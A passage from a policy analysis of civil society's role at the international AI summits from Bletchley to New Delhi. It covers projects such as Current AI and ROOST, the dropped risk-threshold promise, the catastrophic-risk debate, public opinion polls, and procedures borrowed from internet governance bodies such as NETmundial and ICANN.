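Current AI could fairly be described as a response to the experts, but it is also a poor match for what citizens wanted. Making AI free for everyone was one of the citizens' controversial ideas, because voters disagreed about whether to spend money on it. They were also divided on using AI to tackle public interest problems.

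By July 2026, 17 months after its launch, Current AI had only just started spending. Stanciuc reports that commitments had passed $400 million, so the total had apparently grown little since the first announcement. That is about 16% of the five-year target, and more than a quarter of the five years had passed. The money is a real result and far more than most civil society projects receive, but the free public alternative does not exist yet.

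### Online safety tools, job observatories and an energy ranking

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit, also launched at the summit. It gives online platforms free, open-source software for finding and reviewing harmful material, such as images of child sexual abuse. Small platforms that cannot afford their own safety teams can use the same tools as large ones. Its supporters include Google, OpenAI and the games company Roblox.

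The request in the citizens' consultation closest to ROOST was for moderation of platforms, with a system like the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European safety rules. Citizens wanted a rule for platforms, whereas ROOST offers software that platforms can choose to use. Companies, foundations and technical experts created the project and announced it at the summit. They did not need to persuade a government, so ROOST shows that outside groups can use a summit to publicise their own projects, but not that they can change what governments agree.

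The observatories on AI and work, in 11 countries, are closer to what participants requested. Citizens wanted governments to anticipate job losses, and experts wanted an international task force on disruption to the labour market. The contact group on work is a more likely source than the consultation, because it had been preparing the network of observatories and its members included workers' representatives. Citizens also wanted protection for people whose jobs AI changes. An observatory can inform a government that people need this protection, but cannot provide it.

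Of the four commitments, the energy ranking most clearly matches an outside request. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* records that experts asked for a "GreenAI Leaderboard" and compulsory efficiency standards. The AI Energy Score leaderboard, which compares how much energy AI models use, launched at the summit. But Hugging Face, the AI company behind the ranking, had been working on energy ratings before the consultation opened, so the experts may have been supporting a project that some of them already knew about.

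Instead of compulsory standards, the summit produced a voluntary coalition for sustainable AI with 91 partners, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*. A ranking can embarrass a company with a wasteful model only if somebody can measure that model. The companies with the most popular closed models have the least reason to help with those measurements.

Campaigners may have influenced what the summits discussed more than they influenced any single project. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp ask whether the summit was a missed opportunity, but they also conclude that the debate about AI's own sustainability has entered international politics and is "there to stay". They run AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the subject, so they have reason to welcome that outcome. India did keep efficiency among its seven themes a year later.

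| Project | Did outsiders ask first? | Did the host already want it? | What carried over | Did anyone carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | Experts did, in general terms | Yes, a French commission had proposed a similar fund | The public interest purpose | Funded; spending began in 2026 |
| ROOST | No close request | Unclear | Little from the consultation | Yes, by its founders |
| Work observatories | Yes, for something similar | Yes, a contact group was preparing them | Anticipating job losses, not protecting workers | Launched; effect unclear |
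| Energy ranking | Yes, though work had already begun | Probably, since environment was a summit theme | The ranking, not the compulsory standards | Yes, voluntarily |

Outsiders helped to design, fund or run all four commitments, which is not true of the declarations. But none of the four is a clear case of a government acting because civil society asked it to.

### The 55% score

The Future Society, which had run the expert part of the consultation, found in an article of 28 February 2025 that the summit had implemented 55% of the consultation's recommendations.

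"Implemented" can't mean much more than "announced" here, because the article came out 17 days after the summit ended, when Current AI had not spent any money and the observatories had barely begun. A score taken two years later could be higher or lower, depending on which announcements produced results.

The Future Society must have reached its 55% by giving partial credit for some items or by scoring a different list. The experts' report proposed 15 deliverables, of which eight would be 53% and nine would be 60%. Partial credit is sensible, since the summit delivered the energy ranking without the compulsory standards, but it makes the total depend heavily on the scorer's judgement, such as whether to count that result as half a success or as a failure.

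The scorer was not a neutral party. A high score would show that the consultation had been worth holding, and a low one would help The Future Society to argue for more action. It does deserve credit for naming two large gaps:

- The summit set no thresholds for pausing AI development, which 68% of citizens supported.
- It created no mechanism to hold companies accountable, which 77% supported.

Neither request is among the 15 popular ideas in the online vote, so the percentages probably come from individual proposals or a different grouping of them. They are also shares of volunteers' votes, not of public opinion. The gaps are still informative because both measures would have restricted companies.

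The survey of 44 civil society organisations held just after the summit suggests that counting all recommendations equally hides which ones mattered most to these groups. Jeanmaire and colleagues say that Current AI, the work observatories and the energy ranking partly addressed gaps in governance. In their survey, however, "AI for Good" collaborations came eighth out of ten priorities, with 3.77 points, and protection for sustainability, equity and labour came ninth, with 3.57. The top two priorities, binding red lines and compulsory audits, scored about three points more, and the summit delivered neither. Because the groups voted after the summit, they may have ranked some subjects lower because France had just dealt with them, but that would hardly explain a gap of three points.

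The consultation and the summit's outcome were likely to overlap anyway, because the organisers had chosen the summit's themes by the summer of 2024 and the experts then wrote their contributions on those themes. Even if France had ignored all the responses, it would still have launched something on work, the environment and the public interest. The score compares only the requests with the outcome. To show that the consultation made a difference, The Future Society would need to compare the plans from before December 2024, when officials received the consultation results, with the plans from afterwards.

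### The promise on risk thresholds

The Seoul summit offers a simpler case, because ministers there promised to work with outsiders on thresholds for severe AI risks.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries would develop proposals "alongside AI companies, civil society, and academia" for discussion ahead of the Paris summit. This is a "commitment" in the title but an "ambition" in the text, which does not name an official, meeting or organisation to start the work.

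Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would decide the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would decide where risks become severe. Outsiders could at least check the companies, because 16 of them had promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. According to the ITU, a civil society tracker later found that six had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

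The governments' part of the work seems to have stalled. Donelan promised that Britain would "continue to play the leading role", but the prime minister called a general election the same day, and their party lost it six weeks later. France took over as host. Its contact group on trust was the natural place for the work, but the projects the group reported were on other subjects.

The European think tank Centre for Future Generations reminded governments of the promise in its *Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. It urged the countries that had signed at Seoul to agree on practical steps towards compatible risk management, "beginning with risk thresholds", and cited the French envoy Anne Bouverot's own wish for concrete actions instead of more voluntary commitments. The experts in the consultation also asked for clear thresholds.

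Even some AI safety specialists did not make the governments' thresholds a priority. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the British research organisation GovAI, argued that the summits' credibility depended on keeping the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul. It said progress updates were especially needed on the companies' safety frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of AI safety institutes, but did not include the governments' thresholds in that list.

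The Paris Statement did not mention thresholds. In April 2025, Jeanmaire and colleagues suggested that India set up technical working groups to define red lines and risk thresholds, and check whether earlier safety commitments had been kept. India set up a working group on safe and trusted AI, but the group produced a collection of testing tools and a guidance note on national policy. The Delhi declaration has no thresholds either.

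The change of host is a poor excuse for the missing proposals, because France, India and Switzerland all signed the Seoul text. Officials may have continued the work in private, and Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 certainly made agreement harder. But nobody publicly explained why the proposals had not appeared, and there was no secretariat that outside groups could ask.

On the four questions, this case is the opposite of the energy ranking. The hosts wanted the thresholds, the declaration named civil society as a partner and the subject was specific. But no one was responsible for acting on the declaration, so the proposals never reached a summit.

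Calls for firmer limits have continued. AI companies have since signed President Macron's "Paris Call" on AI safety and security, and a safety group has complained that it is too weak, according to news stories listed in *When The Chips Are Down*, a late 2026 episode of the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech.

### More speaking, no more deciding

The thresholds case fits the "participation paradox" that Hickok and colleagues describe, in which civil society is invited to speak more often without gaining power over decisions.

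Their description is broadly right, but the record is not uniformly bad, since France's contact groups gave outsiders a part in shaping some projects. The two trends are also less paradoxical than they sound. A host needs only a room and an hour to add another panel, but if outsiders join the drafting, a minister may have to give something up, so a host can keep adding panels for years without coming any closer to sharing decisions.

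A larger problem is that governments may make the most important decisions outside the summits. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, attended the Paris summit as delegates, which gave them the access other critics wanted. They argued in *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* that governments and industry were setting the terms of the AI race in closed-door conversations outside the summit. If so, helping to draft the declaration would not have given civil society a say over the investments and deregulation that worried the two delegates most.

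Some critics go further and argue that outside groups, by attending, help a host present decisions as more widely supported than they are. There is evidence for this from Seoul, where the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, credited "governments, companies, academia, civil society from various countries" with strengthening AI safety together, in a statement included in the UK government's announcement. He could say this because the nine academic and civil society bodies on the guest list were present, although they had not necessarily agreed with the result.

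Groups that attend can reasonably reply that they leave with contacts, allies and sometimes money, which can matter at the next summit even if the groups changed nothing at the last one. Seven organisations, including Wikimedia France, the campaign network Avaaz and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, ran the Paris side event that led to the list of ten priorities. The published list quotes Jhalak Kakkar on why the Global South needs a place in AI governance. Less than a year later, Kakkar's centre in Delhi co-organised the largest civil society programme around the Indian summit.

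Public debate may benefit too. Computer Weekly found a consensus that the Paris summit had made more room for competing visions of AI, though with no guarantee that they would prevail. CSIS was less encouraging about who heard them, observing that while companies and investors looked for business, everyone else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

The contacts and funds are real, but they are means of influence and shouldn't count as influence. A coalition that forms in Paris, meets again in Delhi and gets a sentence into the Geneva declaration will have been worth the effort. If it only produces another list of priorities at each summit, it will have helped its members more than the people they speak for. Mozilla, which has paid for a good deal of this activity, accepts that taking part is not enough without follow-through, according to Digital Journal's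 *How to build AI as a force for social good?* (2025).

Staying away from a summit also has drawbacks. Kak and Myers West attended the Paris summit as delegates, which made their criticism of it harder to dismiss. A boycott by one rights group would probably go unnoticed among hundreds of organisations, and the host could give its place to a friendlier group. A joint refusal by the best-known groups would embarrass the host more, but is unlikely because they disagree about too much.

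A group can reduce the risk of appearing to endorse a result it dislikes by publishing dated requests before the host starts drafting and later reporting which ones the host accepted. Hickok and colleagues point out that without formal tracking of commitments, participants cannot tell whether their efforts are worthwhile. The civil society tracker of the Seoul promises showed that outsiders can do some of this tracking, at least for promises with a deadline and a named company.

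## Wide participation and the focus on catastrophic risk

In the roughly 15 months between the Bletchley and Paris summits, catastrophic risk disappeared from the declarations and attendance grew from about 150 people to over 1,000. This sharpened an older dispute. Some researchers think a small meeting on one danger can reach agreement, and that wider agendas pushed that danger aside. Many rights groups reply that the focus on future catastrophe suited large companies and hid the harm AI already does. Some people in both camps say much the same laws would address both concerns.

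### The case for a narrow summit

Soon after the Paris summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme AI risks, argued for a narrow agenda in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. He wrote that Bletchley had a few clear aims: to strengthen the science of frontier risk, to have companies present and improve their safety frameworks, and to start cooperation on cross-border dangers. The UN, the OECD and the G20 were already working on wider social questions. France then expanded the agenda to innovation and economic opportunity, and participants who wanted to present work on security threats had to do so in hotels around Paris.

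Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against putting extreme risk, diversity, social harms and growth all on the next summit's agenda. He thought this would set their supporters against each other and at best produce "watered down outputs". He wanted a separate process for safety and security, with technical experts closely involved. He also expected the Trump administration to accept rules on a few advanced models more readily than broad regulation.

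This division of labour works only if the other forums can deal with the other concerns. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) point out in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the technology chief executives who attend the AI summits ignore other global governance meetings. A union that took a complaint about automated management to the OECD might get a careful hearing but never meet the people who run the companies.

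### The arithmetic of agreement

Unanimous agreement becomes less likely as more governments take part. If each government has a 0.98 probability of accepting a text and decides independently of the others, the probability that all of them accept is 0.98 raised to the power of the number of governments. Extra topics also make agreement less likely, because each one gives every government another reason to refuse.

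| Governments | Separate topics | Chance that one government accepts one topic | Chance that all accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 28 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

A text that the 28 countries at Bletchley would probably agree on would probably fail with 90 countries, even if each government were just as willing to agree. Tripling the number of topics reduces the chance of agreement almost as much as tripling the number of governments.

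A host can avoid this problem if negotiators delete contested words until each government is almost certain to accept. In that case, shown in the last row, 90 governments will probably all sign. Something like this may have happened in Delhi, where 89 countries endorsed a text that does not contain the word "risk". By this calculation, bland declarations are more likely than failed summits.

The calculation also overstates how hard it is to agree. Governments often follow their allies, so their decisions are not independent. A summit can also go ahead without unanimity, as France's did when it published its statement without American or British support. The calculation also does not explain Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries agreed on a more precise text than the leaders of ten countries did.

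The calculation's main limit is that civil society does not sign the declarations. If a host invited 300 campaigners to a meeting of 28 governments on a single subject, the calculated chance of agreement would still be 0.57. The calculation therefore supports having fewer governments or fewer topics, not fewer guests. Guests could affect the chance of agreement indirectly by persuading a host to add topics, but the French government had its own reasons to add investment and innovation.

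Someone can support a summit's focus on catastrophic risk and still want wider participation. In *After the Summit*, Hawes and Hall (2023) welcomed the Bletchley agreement because it included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, and because no other forum seemed about to start similar work on long-term risk. They doubted that the agreement had held back cooperation on better-understood harms, but found it much harder to answer the complaint that many organisations working on human rights and safety had been left out.

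### Whether the focus on catastrophe helped large companies

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was one of the few people from civil society in the room with leaders and executives on the second day of the Bletchley summit. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she told them that a handful of companies controlled the chips, cloud computing and data that AI depends on. She said the summit was treating ever-larger models as inevitable, and that larger models would make everyone more dependent on those companies. She also asked whom "safety" was meant to protect.

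In the open letter of October 2023, the signatories similarly objected that the companies building frontier systems were also trying to shape the rules for them. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, quoted by Cantwell-Corn, said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias. If she was right, ministers as well as companies had a reason to prefer discussing future risks.

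The critics claim that large companies benefited and that present harms lost attention. There is some support for the first claim. Hawes and Hall thought it reasonable to suspect that technology companies had strongly influenced Bletchley's focus. But companies did at least as well once that focus had gone. CSIS reports that none of the companies that had kept their Seoul promises presented a safety framework in Paris, and that they used the summit to show new products. France announced more than €109 billion of investment.

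*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether talk of catastrophe caused the excitement and investment that companies profited from. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that faster development then made more people worry about catastrophe.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence on the second claim. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated different dangers.

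The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which participants in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. In one experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but the effect was borderline and did not reappear in a larger follow-up experiment.

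The experiments are good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one thing at a time. They are weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff, money and agenda time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

The declarations offer a rough test of whether the focus on catastrophic risk drew governments' attention away from present harms. If it did, removing that focus should have led them to pay more attention to those harms. Instead, the Paris Statement weakened the commitment on human rights, and the Delhi declaration omitted the subject. Deshmukh and colleagues, who are critical of the early focus, also observe that the Bletchley summit provoked a heated debate about existing harms. A narrow summit may have given those harms more publicity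 than a broad one that mentioned them without provoking debate.

### Testing, disclosure and liability

Some organisations in both camps would rather campaign for laws that address both concerns. The Center for AI Safety works mainly on catastrophic risk, but its *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorses two proposals from the AI Now Institute. One would make developers of general-purpose models legally liable for harm, and the other would have regulators examine a model's data and design as well as its final use. The Center also supports human oversight of automated decisions, as the European Union had proposed. A person able to override a system could correct a biased decision or shut down a dangerous model.

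The joint statement by Bletchley participants, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and 11 others signed, rests on the same idea. The signatories argued that a society without laws to deal with current problems would be unprepared for future ones. They wanted compulsory testing, transparency and legal liability.

The two camps also made similar criticisms of the Seoul summit. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute and Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute both compared AI with medicines, where companies do not write their own safety rules and a regulator can keep a product off the market. Davies thought companies had all the leverage in a voluntary system because they could walk away. Bello wanted serious discussion of every risk, whether speculative or already occurring.

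A campaign in Britain shows how such an alliance can work. In August 2025 PauseAI UK, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, released a letter from 60 MPs and peers. They accused Google DeepMind of breaking international safety pledges by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without details of its safety testing. Signatories included Baroness Kidron, the children's rights campaigner, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Google said it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after releasing it. A legal duty to publish test results before release would have helped both campaigners worried about children and those worried about weapons.

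One law can require both kinds of testing, but the tests differ. Checking whether a lending model penalises people for their postcode requires an examiner to see how a bank uses it. Specialists have to test securely, before release, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Even under a single law, a regulator with 50 staff would have to choose between the two kinds of testing.

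Liability also suits some harms better than others. A worker wrongly dismissed by an algorithm can sue for lost wages. But a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns, so the threat of damages may not make it careful enough.

Some demands could conflict. Kak wants to reduce the dominance of a few companies, but someone who fears a race to build dangerous AI might not welcome more competitors. Testing, disclosure and liability would still be enough for a joint proposal to a summit host, who would find it harder to dismiss than two rival proposals.

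### Both camps' disappointment with Paris

People in both camps called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. Among those worried about advanced AI, Dario Amodei used the phrase in a statement published by Anthropic, the AI company he runs. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI had already called the leaked draft "a wasted opportunity", according to Transformer.

Critics who wanted less focus on existential threats were also dissatisfied. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from such threats in *The Paris AI Summit*, but still used "missed opportunity" in their subtitle. In *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Davies reports that David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Euronews the text did not deal adequately with "real-world risks and harms".

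Kak and Myers West complained that the summit had offered workers retraining when they needed a decisive say over how employers used AI. They also said it had treated AI as a tool for sustainability while neglecting the strain AI itself puts on the climate. They blamed an "arms race" that favoured a few companies.

Campaigners often use the phrase, and the 2023 letter had used it about Bletchley. But the reactions suggest that Paris did not shift attention from future catastrophe to present harms, since AI-ethics researchers would then be expected to be pleased. Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the catastrophic-risk side, also noticed that discussion of current harms was muted. Investment and national competition seem to have displaced both concerns.

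Some people judged the Paris summit by its projects and were more positive. Mike Bracken, of the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that new institutions and money mattered far more than the statement, and pointed to Current AI and the sustainability coalition. That is a reasonable defence of the summit, but it does not address the complaint that governments had stopped discussing the most serious risks.

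### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris Statement, which makes it harder to tell what the wider guest list changed. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Times, as cited by RUSI, reported that they had also insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. France evidently did not accept all of these demands, since the statement's title refers to sustainable AI for "the planet".

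The American position had changed with the presidency. Vice President JD Vance began his speech by saying he had not come to talk about AI safety. As Shivaram (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, this echoed President Trump's criticism of the more cautious Biden administration.

The British government gave a different reason, that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not properly address national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain may have been defending the Bletchley agenda, while Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data wondered whether ministers were just trying to please Trump and American investors. Britain's public explanation fits the first interpretation, but a government trying to please Washington would be unlikely to admit it.

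Catastrophic risk seems to have been missing because the host didn't take the subject seriously. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The refusals cannot explain the omission, because the draft of 30 January had already left the subject out. French officials may have been trying to keep the new American administration's support, but if so, they would probably have cut the language on diversity too.

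### Four summits and too many differences

| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed | 28 | 10 (leaders); 27 (ministers) | 58 | 89 |
| Outside groups | 46 academic and civil society bodies | 9 such bodies | Many, mainly on the first day | Open to the public, but no civil society on the leaders' day |
| Host's main interest | Frontier safety | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Investment and adoption | Access and development |
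| US president | Biden | Biden | Trump | Trump |
| Did the US sign? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Severe or catastrophic risk in the text | Yes | Yes, in the ministers' text | No | No |

So much changed between Seoul and Paris that comparing the two summits cannot show what effect wider participation had. Bletchley and Seoul are easier to compare because Britain helped to host both and Biden was US president throughout. From Bletchley to Seoul, the number of academic and civil society bodies fell sharply, and the ministers' text became more specific about severe risks. The smaller meeting may explain the change in the text, but the ministers also had six more months of work to draw on, including the interim edition of the international scientific report on AI safety.

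The size of the audience almost certainly did little to weaken the summit declarations on catastrophic risk. Guests could have weakened a declaration only by influencing it before governments finished it. In Delhi, the substance of the text was settled six days before the crowds arrived, and in Paris, EU governments had approved the statement before the summit opened. Outside groups may have influenced earlier drafts through the preparatory bodies, but nothing suggests that they asked governments to remove catastrophic risk.

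### What the public wants

American public opinion, at least, gave governments little reason for dropping catastrophic risk. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

The poll asked about something AI "could potentially" do, so a person could be concerned without thinking it likely. It also followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. However, other surveys have also found general unease about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys that used random samples, and in all five more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9%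 were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the first group was about twice the size of the second.

Most Americans also wanted governments to act on their concern. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, a position close to the common ground between the two camps. Fewer supported a halt: 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same preference for slowing over stopping. PauseAI's central demand therefore has substantial support but not a majority. In the French consultation, 68% had supported thresholds for pausing development, though those voters had volunteered to take part.

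In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. This split does not exactly match the one between the campaigners' two camps, because the first answer could cover concerns from both, such as biological weapons and government surveillance.

Experts are similarly divided. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick the three kinds of risk that worried them most for the period up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. A summit limited to any one of these risks would have left out the main worries of most of the experts.

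Campaigners have noticed that warnings of extinction attract attention but may not keep it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Their tests of messages on 1,063 people suggested that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they have both practical experience and a professional interest in better messages.

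The Future of Life Institute has used both approaches. In 2025 it promoted a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported building it. In March 2026 it promoted a broad coalition's "Pro-Human AI Declaration", which also warns about AI replacing people at work and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Unions and the AI Now Institute had brought the same concerns to Bletchley.

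## Lessons from internet governance

Rights groups, academics and engineers have taken part in internet policy under written procedures for more than 20 years. Hickok and colleagues want the AI summits to learn from the World Summit on the Information Society, the Internet Governance Forum and NETmundial, a meeting in Brazil. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, goes further than all three by letting non-governmental groups share in its decisions.

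### The World Summit on the Information Society

The UN held this summit in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. A non-governmental organisation that wanted to attend applied to the secretariat, which checked that the organisation's work was relevant and recommended whether to accredit it. Governments then decided at a preparatory meeting. Accredited groups could submit documents, sit in the plenary and speak in slots set aside for observers. When governments started to negotiate the text, they usually asked the observers to leave. Accredited groups therefore reached the second of the five degrees of participation, speaking.

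In Geneva, governments could not agree on who should oversee the internet's technical core, so they asked the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to set up a working group. Its 40 members came from governments, companies and civil society, and took part as individuals with equal standing. They held open consultations between their closed meetings and wrote a joint report, so the civil society members reached the fourth degree, drafting. The report proposed a regular forum where anyone could discuss internet policy, and governments agreed in Tunis to create one.

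The accreditation process failed because it let governments keep out their critics. In 2005 they refused to admit Human Rights in China, a campaign group based in New York, after China objected.

### The Internet Governance Forum

The forum has met every year since 2006. Registration is free, and anyone who attends can speak in the open sessions. The UN Secretary-General appoints an advisory group of about 40 people from governments, business, civil society and the "technical community", the engineers and organisations that keep the network running. The group consults the public, picks the themes, invites and scores workshop proposals, and decides the programme.

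A rights group with a seat on the advisory group shapes the agenda, which is the third degree of participation, while other participants speak. Nobody negotiates a declaration, so there is no text to draft.

The clearest result of the Internet Governance Forum is that more than 170 national, regional and youth forums now follow its model. But its open programme has not always protected speakers from governments. At the 2009 meeting in Egypt, UN security staff took down a poster for a book about internet censorship because it mentioned China's "Great Firewall".

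### NETmundial and the São Paulo guidelines

NETmundial is the closest match to an AI summit, because a single government hosted it as a one-off event. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of US surveillance, and Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, turned out to have been a target. Brazil called a meeting on the principles for governing the internet and held it in São Paulo about six months later, on 23 and 24 April 2014. It worked like this:

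1. The organisers invited written contributions from anyone and received more than 180.
2. A committee with members from governments, companies, civil society, and the academic and technical community turned them into a draft.
3. The organisers put the draft online a little over a week before the meeting, and people posted more than 1,300 comments on it.
4. In the hall, each of the four groups had its own microphone, and the chairs took one speaker from each in turn. A minister had the same two minutes as a student.
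5. Drafting committees with members from all four groups revised the text in the evenings, while other participants could watch but not speak.

Participants reached the fourth degree, drafting, and came close to the fifth, because the meeting adopted its statement by broad agreement instead of asking governments to sign. The statement said that mass and arbitrary surveillance undermines trust in the internet, a notable result with American officials present. The main failure was on net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic equally. Many contributors wanted it among the principles, but it ended up on a list of subjects for later discussion. Russia and Cuba objected to the final statement, and India withheld its support.

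A second meeting in São Paulo, in April 2024, produced guidelines for running such processes. They cover every stage, from defining the issue and identifying whom it affects to drafting, responding to comments, explaining the decision and reviewing the results. Under the guidelines, organisers should also take account of unequal power among participants. Civil society again helped to draft the document.

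The São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, produced at the NETmundial+10 meeting in April 2024, include a checklist for involving outside groups in governance. The Global Network Initiative recommends the checklist for AI, but it is voluntary. In September 2024, governments adopted the UN's Global Digital Compact. They had consulted outside groups but negotiated the text among themselves.

### ICANN

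ICANN is a California-based non-profit founded in 1998. Universities, charities and digital rights groups hold six seats on the council that manages policy for general domains such as .com and .org, the same number as business users. A working group open to anyone drafts a policy and publishes it for comment, and the council votes on it. If a large enough majority approves, ICANN's board must adopt the policy unless more than two-thirds of the directors vote against it. Governments advise the board through a committee.

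This is the fifth degree, at which civil society takes part in deciding, although it shares the decision with companies. Its greatest success came in 2016, when the US government gave up its oversight of the domain name system under a plan that ICANN's mixed working groups had spent two years writing. The US had said in advance that it would not accept a plan led by governments.

ICANN also shows the limits of a vote. Civil society had a say on privacy through its seat on the council, but a law made outside ICANN settled the dispute. For nearly 20 years, ICANN required companies that sold domain names to publish the buyers' names, addresses and telephone numbers. Rights groups wanted more privacy, while trademark owners and police forces wanted access, and successive working groups failed to agree. ICANN restricted publication only in May 2018, when a new European data protection law was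 about to make the old practice illegal.

### The critics and the replies

Critics often complain that companies dominate any process that is open to all. Alanoca and Okolo note that almost half the speakers at the 2025 AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency holds in Geneva every year, came from technology companies. They also say that the organisers censored Abeba Birhane, a researcher who criticises AI's effects on society.

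NETmundial gave each group a separate microphone, which partly addresses the problem of unequal numbers. If 300 company lobbyists and 30 campaigners attend, each group still gets the same number of turns to speak. But separate microphones can't make up for unequal preparation. Closing summits to outside groups would not help either, since large companies can meet ministers without a summit.

Paying for participation is a harder problem, as it is at the AI summits. ICANN meets three times a year on different continents, and its working groups can last for years. Travel grants and online participation help, but the months of work between meetings are a larger burden than the travel.

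Critics of the Internet Governance Forum have long called it a talking shop. Its defenders reply that governments and companies speak more freely when what they say is not binding, and that ideas from the forum reach bodies that do have power. Both points are plausible, but the second is hard to prove. ICANN can do more because a company that wants to run a domain has to sign a contract with it. An AI summit has no comparable control, so even full voting rights over its declaration would give civil society less power than six seats at ICANN.

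Governments kept the final word at the World Summit, as they do at the AI summits. At least some governments answer to voters, while the groups that attend mostly chose themselves. That is a good reason not to give campaigners a veto, but it does not justify hiding the draft from them. Governments have allowed more participation elsewhere. According to Renaissance Numérique, non-governmental groups can vote directly in some efforts to write technical standards.

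### What a new host could copy

The AI summits have no standing rules or secretariat, which rules out some of these procedures but fewer than one might expect.

| Procedure | What it needs | Could a single host use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation under published criteria | A small office and an appeal route | Yes |
| Public comments on a draft | A website, and a draft that is ready early | Yes |
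| Separate speaking queues | A firm chair | Yes |
| Mixed drafting committee | Governments' consent | Yes for a summary or a side text; difficult for the declaration |
| Advisory group with rotating members | A body that outlasts one summit | Only if successive hosts share it |
| Votes for non-governmental groups | A legal entity with something to control | No |

Brazil also had no secretariat to inherit, and it used the first four procedures within six months. It had advantages that an AI host lacks. The meeting dealt with one broad subject, the Snowden revelations had put the US government on the defensive, and no head of state had to sign anything. Even so, Brazil's example makes it hard for a host to argue that public comments or separate queues are impractical at a one-off summit.

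An advisory group would be the most valuable addition. If Switzerland and the next host appointed it together, and half its members stayed on for the following summit, outside groups would not have to start again each time.

### The UN's review and its panel on AI

Since 2025 the UN has tried three ways of involving outside groups, one of them in its 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The Kenyan and Albanian ambassadors who led the talks published drafts and took written comments. An informal sounding board passed on the views of outside groups, and digital rights organisations sent in a five-point plan for opening up the process, followed by eight more practical requests. In December 2025 the General Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, which many of these groups had wanted. Most groups at the AI summits had no similar chance to see and comment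 on drafts, but governments negotiated the final wording of the UN review.

The other two are new bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly resolution that created both, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits them to non-military uses of AI. It requires an open call for panel members under published criteria. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members can share a nationality or an employer.

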